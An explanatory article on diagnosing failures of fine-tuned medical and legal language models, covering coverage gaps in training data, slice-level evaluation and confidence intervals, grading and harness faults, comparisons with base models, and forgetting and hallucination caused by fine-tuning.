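# Missing training data as a cause of failures in fine-tuned clinical and legal models

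## What a coverage gap is and what else could explain the failure

Fine-tuning means training a general language model further on examples of a job that developers want it to do well, such as answering clinicians' questions or summarising legislation. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and it has already learned from a very large body of text how to answer questions and write prose. Each training example usually pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as a medical question with a good answer or a bill with a good summary. The training procedure compares the model's output with the one in the example and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer.

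A sub-skill is a part of such a job that a developer can test separately, such as answering cardiology questions or reporting sums of money. A model can be good at some sub-skills and bad at others. Coverage is how thoroughly the fine-tuning examples demonstrate a sub-skill. A coverage gap exists when those examples are too few or too poor for the model to learn the sub-skill reliably. A small share of the examples doesn't by itself mean there is a gap, because a small share of a large dataset can still be many examples. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 217,000 questions from eight public medical datasets. Cardiology made up 3.7% of them, which is still about 8,000 questions.

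*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, gives two hypothetical examples of what a coverage gap might do. In one, a medical assistant does well on general clinical questions but fails on cardiology cases because its training data held too little cardiology, and so could mislead clinicians. In the other, a legal summariser captures most of a bill but consistently omits the appropriations, the money the bill sets aside for spending. The paper reports no incident of either kind.

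The assistant fails on cardiology questions, which many users will never ask, while the summariser omits appropriations from summaries that may otherwise be fine. To detect either failure, a developer needs a test slice, the set of test cases that exercise one sub-skill. The assistant needs a slice of cardiology questions, and the summariser needs one of bills that contain sums of money, with a grader who checks whether the sums appear in the summaries.

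### How an average hides the failure

Suppose that 5% of the questions put to the medical assistant are about cardiology, and that it answers 95% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 60% of the cardiology ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.25% + 3% = 93.25%.

If the assistant were as good at cardiology as at everything else, it would have scored 95%, so its weakness in cardiology lowers its score by 1.75 points. On a 500-question test, the random choice of questions shifts a score like this by about two points either way. Yet the assistant is wrong eight times as often on cardiology questions as on others, and these questions make up 5% of the test but about 30% of its mistakes. Even if it got every cardiology question wrong, it would still score 90.25%. In general, a weak area lowers the overall score by its share of the test multiplied by the drop in accuracy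 within it, and for a rare skill that product is always small.

For the legal summariser, the dilution happens within each output. If a grader marks every summary on ten equally weighted points and one of them covers money, a model that never mentions money can score 90%.

Averages over training data can also hide gaps. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) to give each training example a support score from 0 to 1 (they call it an alignment score) for how well it demonstrates a sub-skill. They describe an example dataset whose average across sub-skills is about 0.50, which looks reasonable, even though individual sub-skills have very little support.

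Researchers in medical imaging described the problem before anyone fine-tuned chatbots for clinics. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it "hidden stratification", meaning that a category the model treats as one thing contains unrecognised subsets. They measured its effect in three ways and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

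The first way was schema completion, in which a specialist decides beforehand which subsets matter and labels the test cases accordingly. On pelvic X-rays, a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method depends on the specialist having thought of the right subsets. Error auditing avoids that by having a specialist look for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist who did this for a widely used chest X-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates cases from non-cases (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain in the picture and 0.77 without one. Four in five test cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The model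 did worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

The remaining method, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to group similar cases and compare their error rates. It worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it separated almost nothing.

The results on those bone and joint X-rays also show that rarity doesn't explain every weak subset. Images showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model did better on them (AUC 0.98) than on abnormal cases as a whole (0.91). Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, and the model did much worse on it (0.76). The signs of that disease are subtle, and the dataset labeled only 60% of such cases as abnormal.

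Later work has found the same pattern with better tools. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was 87% accurate overall but 61% accurate in the worst of 15 groups found by a program. In groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race or type of X-ray view, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. The program grouped images partly by the model's own predictions, and the worst group consists largely of images that the model classified as positive, so the group locates a failure without showing what the images have in common. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the 2019 argument to language models and adds that public leaderboards rarely report results by slice.

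### Why a hidden failure is dangerous

A model's weak area would do less harm if users knew where it was. But users mostly learn what a model can do by using it, usually on common cases. A clinician who has had fifty good answers about infections and dosages has little reason to be more suspicious of the next one, about a heart rhythm.

There is experimental evidence that trust carries over in this way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then corrected their estimates about half as fast as the evidence warranted. A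 user who moves from a strong sub-skill to a weak one is therefore likely to trust the model too much and to be slow to correct this. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), collected nearly 19,000 judgements of how a model would do on one question after people had seen its answer to another. Where mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models of the day.

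Expertise only partly protects against misplaced reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The wrong suggestions were not concentrated in one kind of case, so the study shows misplaced reliance after a good start, but not that trust in an AI's ability at one skill carries over to another. The evidence for that transfer comes from the experiments with lay users.

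### What else could explain the failure

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues define a capability gap as a subgoal (their word for a sub-skill) for which the training examples provide "insufficient support". "Coverage gap" is a plainer name, since the definition concerns the data. The definition's weak point is the word "insufficient". The paper's method, GoalCover, reports a gap when average support falls below a threshold, τ, but the paper never gives τ a value. A single value seems unlikely to work anyway, because how much support is enough depends on the base model. A model that already handles cardiology well may need few cardiology examples or none.

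Without a threshold, it is easy to argue in a circle. The assistant fails at cardiology, so its cardiology examples must have been insufficient, and that insufficiency then explains the failure. No result could count against this reasoning. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses similar reasoning about tasks where a smaller model failed and a larger one succeeded. An LLM judge assigned causes to 48 failures after the fact and attributed 33 of them to examples that did not show the needed behaviour. Those examples were in the prompt, not in fine-tuning data, and nobody supplied the missing ones to see whether the failures went away. Researchers also disagree about why a model is weak in a specialty. *LiveMedBench* (2026) links differences between specialties to the amount of training data, while *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025) attributes weakness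 to limited clinical reasoning.

Besides a coverage gap, there are three kinds of explanation to rule out, because each calls for a different repair. Collecting more cardiology examples is slow and expensive, and the work would be wasted if missing data weren't the cause.

| Explanation | Medical assistant | Legal summariser | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Too few cardiology examples, or examples with wrong answers | Training summaries leave out the sums | Add or correct examples of the sub-skill |
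| General performance limit | The questions need reasoning that the model cannot carry through | The model loses track of figures scattered over a long bill | A stronger base model, retrieval, a tool such as a calculator, or a person |
| Damage done by fine-tuning | The base model got these questions right | The base model listed the sums when asked | Change the training, merge with a general model, or return to the base model |
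| Fault in input, instructions or grading | Test results never reach the model, or the answer key is wrong | Software cuts off the end of the bill, or the prompt allows only two sentences | Repair the software, the prompt or the test |

A general performance limit is an error that more examples of the sub-skill would not remove, because the model cannot do what the task needs. Retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model with the question, can help when the model lacks a fact, whether the cause is a limit or a coverage gap. Telling the two apart is the hardest part of the diagnosis. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 600,000 medical examples, but its score on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions, rose only from 12.3% to 16.9%. The small gain could reflect a limit, but it is weak evidence of one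 because the examples were not chosen to teach what those questions demand. A learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples, would be better evidence. If errors on the sub-skill keep falling as good examples of it are added, the cause was a coverage gap.

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The same Apertus model scored 64.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before its medical training and 41.0 after it. A legal summariser with a similar loss might ignore an instruction to list every sum of money, and this would look the same as a failure caused by too few training examples about money. Mixing in 10% general-purpose examples brought Apertus back up to 61.9, but an LLM judge then preferred the tuned model's clinical answers to the base model's only 58% of the time, down from about 80%.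 *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merges the weights of a clinical model with those of a general one, and reports that the merged model keeps both its clinical skill and its ability to follow instructions.

How common the damage is depends on the model and the training. In 2024 Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, found that a small medical model answered 30% of case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly, against 64.3% for its general counterpart. The large versions scored about the same. More recently, another of the models in *Fully Open Meditron* scored slightly higher on general tests after medical training, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no forgetting on German general-knowledge tests after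 clinical training. Running the base model on the same slice is a way to check for damage.

A model can also fail because its input lacks necessary information, even if its training data covered the subject well. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. They were right 66.9% of the time when the case contained enough information and 33.5% when it did not. Part of that difference is a failure by the models to detect that information was missing, but adding training examples on a subject such as cardiology would not fix that.

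A model can also appear to fail because its answers were marked incorrectly. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited a widely used test of medical score calculation and concluded that at least 27% of its reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Marking against those answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. LLM judges also make errors. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge's agreement with medical experts was 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge relied more than the experts did on overlap with the reference answer's wording.

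These explanations can overlap. Ye and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on the original answers and another on corrected answers, and the first copy scored 13.5 points lower on cases that physicians had checked. Bad answers like these are a grading fault if they are in the test and a coverage gap if they are in the training data. Likewise, if a base model reported sums of money but stopped after fine-tuning on summaries that contained none, the failure is both damage from fine-tuning and a coverage gap. Input and grading faults are the ones to rule out first, because if the answer key is wrong, the model may not have failed at all.

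## Confirming that the model fails at the sub-skill

A good model can score poorly on a short test by chance, so before looking for a cause, a developer needs a measurement of the failure that would hold up on new cases. The steps are to name the sub-skill, build a test set for it, decide which kind of error counts, grade the answers and work out how uncertain the result is.

### Naming the sub-skill and building the slice

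The sub-skill's name should be narrow enough that two people sorting test cases would pick the same ones. "Choosing a treatment for an abnormal heart rhythm" is better than "cardiology", because a question about blood thinners after a stroke could go under cardiology or neurology. "Handling money" is also too broad, since a model might find the sums in a bill but assign them to the wrong agencies. A grader can check the narrower "states every amount the bill appropriates, with the right recipient" line by line.

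A developer who already has a large mixed test can use a program to do a first sort of its items by capability. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to describe the capability that each test item needs, then groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad capabilities to narrow ones. A person should still check the groups, because items that don't belong in a group make a weakness harder to see, just as an overall average does.

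The test cases should resemble what users will send and should not appear in the training data, or the model may remember the answers. Some should contain nothing for the model to find. For example, including a few bills that appropriate no money will show whether a summariser invents sums.

### Choosing and grading the error

The Legal Agent Benchmark shows how much the choice of error matters. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released this test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas. Each task gives a short instruction and a folder of client documents to an AI agent, a model that works in many steps and uses tools to read and write files. The agent must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo. Experts wrote more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria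 for marking the work, about 60 per task, and some concern dollar amounts. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) quotes one: "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million." A task passes only if the work meets every criterion.

The best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a November run of the benchmark on private tasks, passed 27.08% of tasks but met 96.30% of the criteria. The task pass rate is the better measure of whether the work is ready, because a lawyer sending a memo to a client cares whether anything is missing. But it reveals little about what is wrong, since a task can fail on any one of 60 criteria. To find out whether the model handles amounts of money poorly, a developer would compute the pass rate on only the criteria about amounts.

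Errors within a slice also differ in kind. A summariser can omit a figure, misstate it or invent one. A reader who sees no figure may look for it in the bill, but a reader who sees a wrong one probably won't, so these errors are worth counting separately. The developer should decide which kind matters before seeing any results, because when there are several kinds, one may well look bad by chance.

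A program can mark multiple-choice answers, and it can look for a sum of money in a summary if it accepts both "$43.2 million" and "$43,200,000". Longer answers need an expert or an LLM judge to mark them, and the LLM judge needs testing too.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model answers six of eight immunology questions correctly. The textbook 95% interval takes the score and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

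0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) = 0.75 ± 0.30

This runs from 45% to 105%, which is impossible. Had the model answered all eight correctly, the formula would have given an interval of zero width, as if eight questions could prove perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that such intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p of n questions, with z = 1.96, is

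[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 41% to 93% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

A score on just eight questions can be consistent with both a model that is usually wrong and one that is nearly always right. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many questions.

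Published comparisons often rely on slices this small. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five models in ten specialties, using 321 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Immunology had eight questions, and cardiology, the largest specialty, had 27. The three OpenAI models scored between 60% and 70% in infectious disease, and the paper suggests that such differences may reflect training data. But infectious disease had only twelve questions, so each of those models must have answered eight correctly, which gives a confidence interval of 39% to 86%. That interval includes the 78.8% they scored on the whole test, so they may have no weakness in infectious disease.

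A small slice can also reverse the ranking of two models by chance. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) had models diagnose simulated patients by talking to them. On general cases, GPT-4 was right 51.6% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 36.6%, but in emergency medicine GPT-3.5 led by 41.9% to 32.3%. The paper spreads 260 specialist cases over nine specialties, and the emergency medicine scores fit 13 and 10 correct diagnoses out of 31. The 95% confidence intervals would then be 26% to 59% for GPT-3.5 and 19% to 50% for GPT-4. Even if GPT-3.5 solved every case that GPT-4 did and three more, two equally good models that disagreed on three cases would show a split that one-sided one time in four.

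Harvey's own first results have the same problem. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) divided the practice areas into three equal groups, found that a different model led each, and concluded that law firms should match the model to the work. Across all tasks, the best model passed only 7.1%, and GPT-5.5, which led one group, passed 2.1%. If these results come from Harvey's private test set of 120 tasks, GPT-5.5 led its group with no more than two or three passes.

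A test set can also contain fewer independent cases than it appears to. If 200 sums of money come from only 20 bills and the software cuts off the end of one bill, every sum in that part fails. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters is also unreliable when data are scarce. A cautious developer would collect more bills rather than more sums per bill.

### Testing many slices at once

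A developer who checks 20 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is equally good at all of them. A low score on the worst slice in a long list is therefore weak evidence that the model is actually worse at that slice.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. For each yes-or-no property on a fixed list, such as whether a question is long, JANUS compares the error rates on test questions with and without that property. It then repeats the comparison many times, shuffling the yes-or-no labels among the questions each time, to show how large a difference chance can produce. If the real difference is clearly larger than those from the shuffled labels, JANUS tests the property on a second set of questions, where the difference must be in the same direction and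 at least ten percentage points.

In a controlled test, a model had to find codes in linked tables. It answered 65% of questions wrong when getting from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, but the gap fell from 67 percentage points in the first set of questions to 48 in the second. Such a drop is common when the same data are used to both pick a pattern and measure it.

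JANUS confirmed no uneven weaknesses in the model on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public tests, but this is weak evidence that there were none. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. With about 150 questions, the difference had to reach about 36 points before JANUS detected it 80% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, found the same patterns with fewer false alarms, so a developer doesn't need a special tool. Someone who suspects one sub-skill in advance and tests only that one on fresh cases doesn't need a correction.

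### Finding failing groups that nobody labelled

Sometimes a developer knows that the model makes odd mistakes but not what they have in common. A program can then cluster the test cases, as in the work on hidden stratification.

Questions can be clustered by something other than subject matter. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped them mainly by which of 18 models got them wrong. It started with 2,664 questions from six public tests and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed. These formed 25 clusters, most of which mixed questions from different tests. The clusters also helped diagnose a model that was not used to form them. A ranking of its weaknesses based on its answers to 50 questions spread across the clusters had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. With 500 questions, random selection worked as well, so the method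 is mainly useful for small tests.

There are reasons for caution about what these clusters mean. All the leading models failed 836 of the questions, which is surprisingly many for tests they had largely mastered, and faulty marking may explain some of these failures. Saban's check against chance is also too easy to pass, because it shuffled the data without refitting the clusters, which naturally fit the original data better.

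Even a random division of a test set has a worst-performing group. For a fairer comparison, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained, then made random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of diseased and healthy patients. Performance varied more across the clusters than across the random groups, in some cases almost twice as much.

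A person still has to decide what a cluster has in common. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced that work by having a program choose which errors a human should label. For several groups of errors on a toxic-comment test, the program sorted errors with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the human labels. People had already defined these groups, so the study provides little evidence about finding new ones.

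In other cases, a developer knows which groups to compare but lacks the records to form them. A hospital may want to compare error rates by age or image quality but have neither on file. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., July 2026) introduced CAPRA, which estimates these attributes from the image itself. CAPRA corrects the estimates using a small set of images with complete records, and keeps them as probabilities instead of assigning each image to one group. On retinal photographs, its groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure 83.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for groups based on image similarity alone. Most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the images had records.

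CAPRA works from a chosen list of attributes, so it makes up for missing records but can't identify a group that nobody has thought of. On chest X-rays, another method matched the recorded attribute better (84.2% against CAPRA's 70.5%). The paper tested only images, but a similar approach might work for text, with a model predicting each question's specialty and specialists correcting a sample.

A cluster of failed cases, whichever method produces it, only suggests that the model fails at a particular sub-skill. To confirm this, the developer has to describe the cluster in words, collect new cases that fit the description and test the model on them.

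### Ruling out causes outside the model

Once the failure has recurred on new cases, the next step is to check everything in the system other than the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Text cut from the input | Save the exact text that reaches the model and search it for the passage it needs | The passage is missing, and the model succeeds once someone restores it |
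| A prompt unlike those in training | Rerun the slice with the wording and layout of the fine-tuning examples | Most of the errors disappear |
| Missing facts | Ask a specialist to answer from the same input, then add the facts and rerun | The specialist can't answer either, and the model succeeds with the facts added |
| Wrong reference answers | Have specialists answer the failed questions without seeing the key or the model's answer | The specialists agree with the model and not with the key |
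| A faulty LLM judge | Give the judge summaries with correct, altered and missing sums | It fails correct summaries or passes altered ones |

The Legal Agent Benchmark has had several of these faults. According to Vals AI's notes on its November version, some runs used to fail outright when the documents exceeded the amount of text a model can take in at once. The software now condenses the earlier material and continues. If a missed passage did reach the model, the developer can test the model on that passage alone. If the model succeeds, the document's length is the problem, which points to a limit of the model rather than a software fault.

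Faults can also occur after the model has done its work. *RRSI* (2026) used the same benchmark and failed every criterion attached to a missing file. The version in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) requires the exact filename, while Harvey's own software accepts close matches. A memo with every sum correct could therefore score zero on the money criteria because its filename is wrong. A sign of this fault is that all the criteria for a file fail together, including those unrelated to money.

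If a model does well with the full record and badly in conversation, its weakness is in asking questions. *AgentClinic* shows how much missing facts can lower accuracy. When Schmidgall and colleagues halved the number of exchanges with the patient from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, although its medical knowledge was the same. Even with 20 exchanges, it gathered only 67% of the relevant information on average.

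Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy and replace a source document that didn't match its task. Specialists who look for such errors should also re-mark some answers that are correct according to the key, because reviewing only the failures can only raise the score.

Judges can score work wrongly when their input is incomplete. The benchmark's software at first dropped tracked changes when it read Word files, so text that an agent had inserted or deleted was missing from the judges' input. Comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts can catch this problem, provided the experts open the original files. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared its judge with attorneys before using the judge's scores. This check matters most when failing one criterion means failing the whole task. A judge that wrongly fails one criterion in a hundred, independently each time,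 would pass a flawless memo with 60 criteria only 55% of the time.

### When the working procedure holds the model back

These checks look for faults in the set-up, but a set-up without faults can also limit a model's performance. In a Stanford course project in spring 2026, two students tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 188 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark. With Harvey's default harness (the software that gives the model documents and tools and collects its work), the model met 40.29% of the criteria. The students then built a harness for legal work that identified the type of task and had the model tie its statements to source documents. The model also had to record its findings, extracted values and calculations before drafting, and then check and repair the draft. With this harness and the same weights, it met 69.14% of the criteria.

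The students report a standard error of about half a point, calculated as if the 11,151 criteria were independent. Even if each task counted as one observation, the standard error of each score would be under four points, so chance can't explain a gain of 29 points.

A developer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked legal skills and started collecting training examples. Fine-tuning on records of the better procedure left the default score at 39.91%, but reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for meeting criteria raised it to 67.49%. Harvey also trains models on tasks built like those in the benchmark.

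The students' harness was not better for every model. It lowered GPT-5.5's score from 85.48% to 75.63%, and the small model never passed a whole task even with it. A developer therefore has to try the model with more than one reasonable setup.

Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, found smaller gains on the full benchmark, where adding legal procedures and checking tools raised the share of criteria met by 7.4 to 13.8 points across three tiers of model. The gain was largest where the starting score was lowest. Lost figures and dates were among the most common errors, so the procedures require the model to reconcile numbers before it finishes. Geng and Liu removed case details from the feedback, but they developed the procedures from failures on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new work. They also concluded that unreliable recall of figures from long documents comes from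 the model itself. If a summariser still omits sums when it has the whole bill in view and must check the figures, it may have this kind of weakness, or it may never have learned from its training examples to report them.

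## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model and with stronger models

If a failure recurs on new cases and the prompt, input and grading are sound, the cause is probably in the model's weights. The model either never had the sub-skill or lost it during fine-tuning. To find out which, a developer can run the same test slice on the fine-tuned model, its base model and a stronger general model. The base model's score shows what fine-tuning changed, and the stronger model's score shows whether any model can do the task from the same input. This takes much less work than collecting new training examples, so it makes sense to do it first.

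### Setting up the comparison

The base model has to be the exact version that fine-tuning started from. Companies often release an open model in two versions, a raw one that has only learned to continue text and an "instruct" one that has also learned to follow instructions. Confusing the two can make fine-tuning look more harmful than it was. In the study by Dorfner and colleagues, the small medical model OpenBioLLM-8B did far worse than its general counterpart, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) lists the raw Llama-3-8B as the starting point of OpenBioLLM-8B, so some of the gap may reflect instruction training that OpenBioLLM-8B never had. The same paper lists an instruct model as the starting point of the larger OpenBioLLM-70B, which did about as well as its general counterpart.

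Each model also needs a prompt that suits it. A fine-tuned model usually works best with the layout of its training examples, while a base model may need fuller instructions or a few worked examples. For each model and each set of questions, Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples. They then ran the test with the combination that had done best on a separate set of questions. When they used one fixed prompt for every model and ignored statistical uncertainty, medical training looked more useful than it was. In a study by Dorfner and colleagues, three medical models produced nothing comprehensible until the researchers moved the clinical case to the end of the prompt.

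Swapping prompts between the models can also help explain a failure. Suppose the base model lists every sum of money in a bill when the prompt asks for them, while the fine-tuned summariser, given its usual short prompt, lists none. If the summariser lists them when given the base model's prompt, it can still find them and has only learned to leave them out. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has weakened either its ability to find the sums or its ability to follow the instruction.

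The same judge should grade all three models. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan et al., 2026), two LLM judges marked the same model's answers to 500 health questions. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 0.247, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.420. Changing the judge between runs could easily hide the effect of fine-tuning or create a false one. The judge also shouldn't be one of the models being compared. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel et al., 2026), physicians compared answers from four AI systems, and three of those systems then judged the same answers. The physicians rated GPT-5.5 lowest for accuracy, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it was the judge.

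Because the models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores. Suppose the base model correctly answers 150 of the 200 questions in a slice, and the fine-tuned model 132. The 95% Wilson intervals, 69% to 80% and 59% to 72%, overlap, so the drop might seem to be due to chance. Now suppose the results for individual questions are as follows:

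| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 120 | 30 |
| Base model wrong | 12 | 38 |

Only the 42 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong show how fine-tuning changed performance. The base model alone got 30 of these right, and the fine-tuned model alone got 12. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, the questions would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (McNemar's test). The 30 questions that only the base model got right are the best place to look for damage from fine-tuning.

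### What each outcome suggests

In the table below, a model succeeds if it reaches the accuracy that the job requires.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Stronger model | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fine-tuning weakened the sub-skill or taught a habit that hides it | Test copies of the model saved during training, and read the training examples |
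| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The same, and the stronger model may have a poor prompt or its own weakness here | The same, after trying another stronger model |
| Fails | Fails, perhaps by less | Succeeds | Open: a coverage gap or a limit of this base model | Check coverage, then test whether more examples reduce the errors |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A limit that all the models share, missing information, or a need for data that no developer has | Ask a specialist to answer from the same input |

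The comparison is most informative when the base model succeeds at a task that the fine-tuned model fails. This shows that a model of this size can do the task with the information supplied, which rules out a general performance limit and an incomplete input. The training data could still be at fault, because fine-tuning on poor examples may have caused the failure.

If only the stronger model succeeds, it may reason better, or it may have been trained on more text about cardiology. Outsiders usually can't check the training data because few companies publish it. One way to narrow down the cause is to give the fine-tuned model the relevant facts along with the question. If it then answers correctly, it can reason about the subject but lacked the necessary knowledge. If it still fails, more facts alone are unlikely to help.

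Another way is to compare the base model with a general model of about the same size. Ren and colleagues did this with MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital records. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.404 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.285. One medical training programme, HuatuoGPT-o1, raised the Llama model's score to 0.373, and another, MedS³, raised it to 0.433. So training could close most or all of the gap, though a developer who saw only the Llama model's original score might have concluded that it had reached its limit. Both programmes also trained the model to reason step by step, so these scores don't show whether it had lacked medical knowledge or practice in reasoning.

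When every general model fails at a task, the reason may be that the necessary data have never left one organisation. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared three models at sorting patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. After fine-tuning on the hospital's data, MacBERT, which has 0.1 billion parameters (weights), did better than a general model and a medical model that each had at least 7 billion. The larger models had no training on that data, so the comparison is weak evidence about their quality. But a developer who had tested only general models could have mistaken a lack of local data for a limit of current AI.

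A slice can contain more than one of these outcomes. Of the 38 questions that both models missed in the example above, the stronger model might answer 25 correctly and miss the other 13. A developer would then have reason to check the training data for the first group and to have a specialist review the questions in the second.

### How fine-tuning does damage

Standard fine-tuning does not penalize the model for getting worse at anything outside the training examples, and the same weights serve many abilities. Forgetting is therefore a side effect of ordinary training, and the model may lose an ability that the developer never thought to test.

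Dorfner and colleagues gave the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and its base model questions about long patient records. When the record contained the answer, the medical model scored 80.2% and the base model 81.7%. When the models had to recognise that the answer was missing, the medical model scored 62.9% and the base model 91.7%. A developer who tested only answerable questions would have seen little difference between the two models. Medical training doesn't always have this effect. Another medical model, JSL-MedMNX-7B, was better than its general counterpart at recognising missing information (52.3% against 42.5%). In the published version of the study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), Dorfner, Dada and colleagues reported that the medical models were more prone overall to hallucinate, meaning to state false information as fact.

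Training on unfamiliar facts is one possible cause of such invention. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what they had already learned. Their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new facts, even though the base model already had much of the knowledge it needed. The researchers concluded that models acquire most of their facts in their original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

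If that is right, fixing the legal and medical failures may require different training data. A summariser is given the sums in a bill as part of its input, so examples can teach it to report them without teaching it new facts. A cardiology assistant may lack the facts it needs, and training it on many new facts could make its other answers less reliable.

There are two main explanations for why new facts do this. One is that a model that learns to give answers it has no basis for becomes more willing to guess. The other is that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports interference as a main cause. In one experiment, the researchers taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented city with a realistic name, was in Greece, and the model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. They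 saw no such effect when they replaced the city's name with a meaningless code, even with many new facts. If a habit of guessing were the main cause, the codes should have led to similar mistakes.

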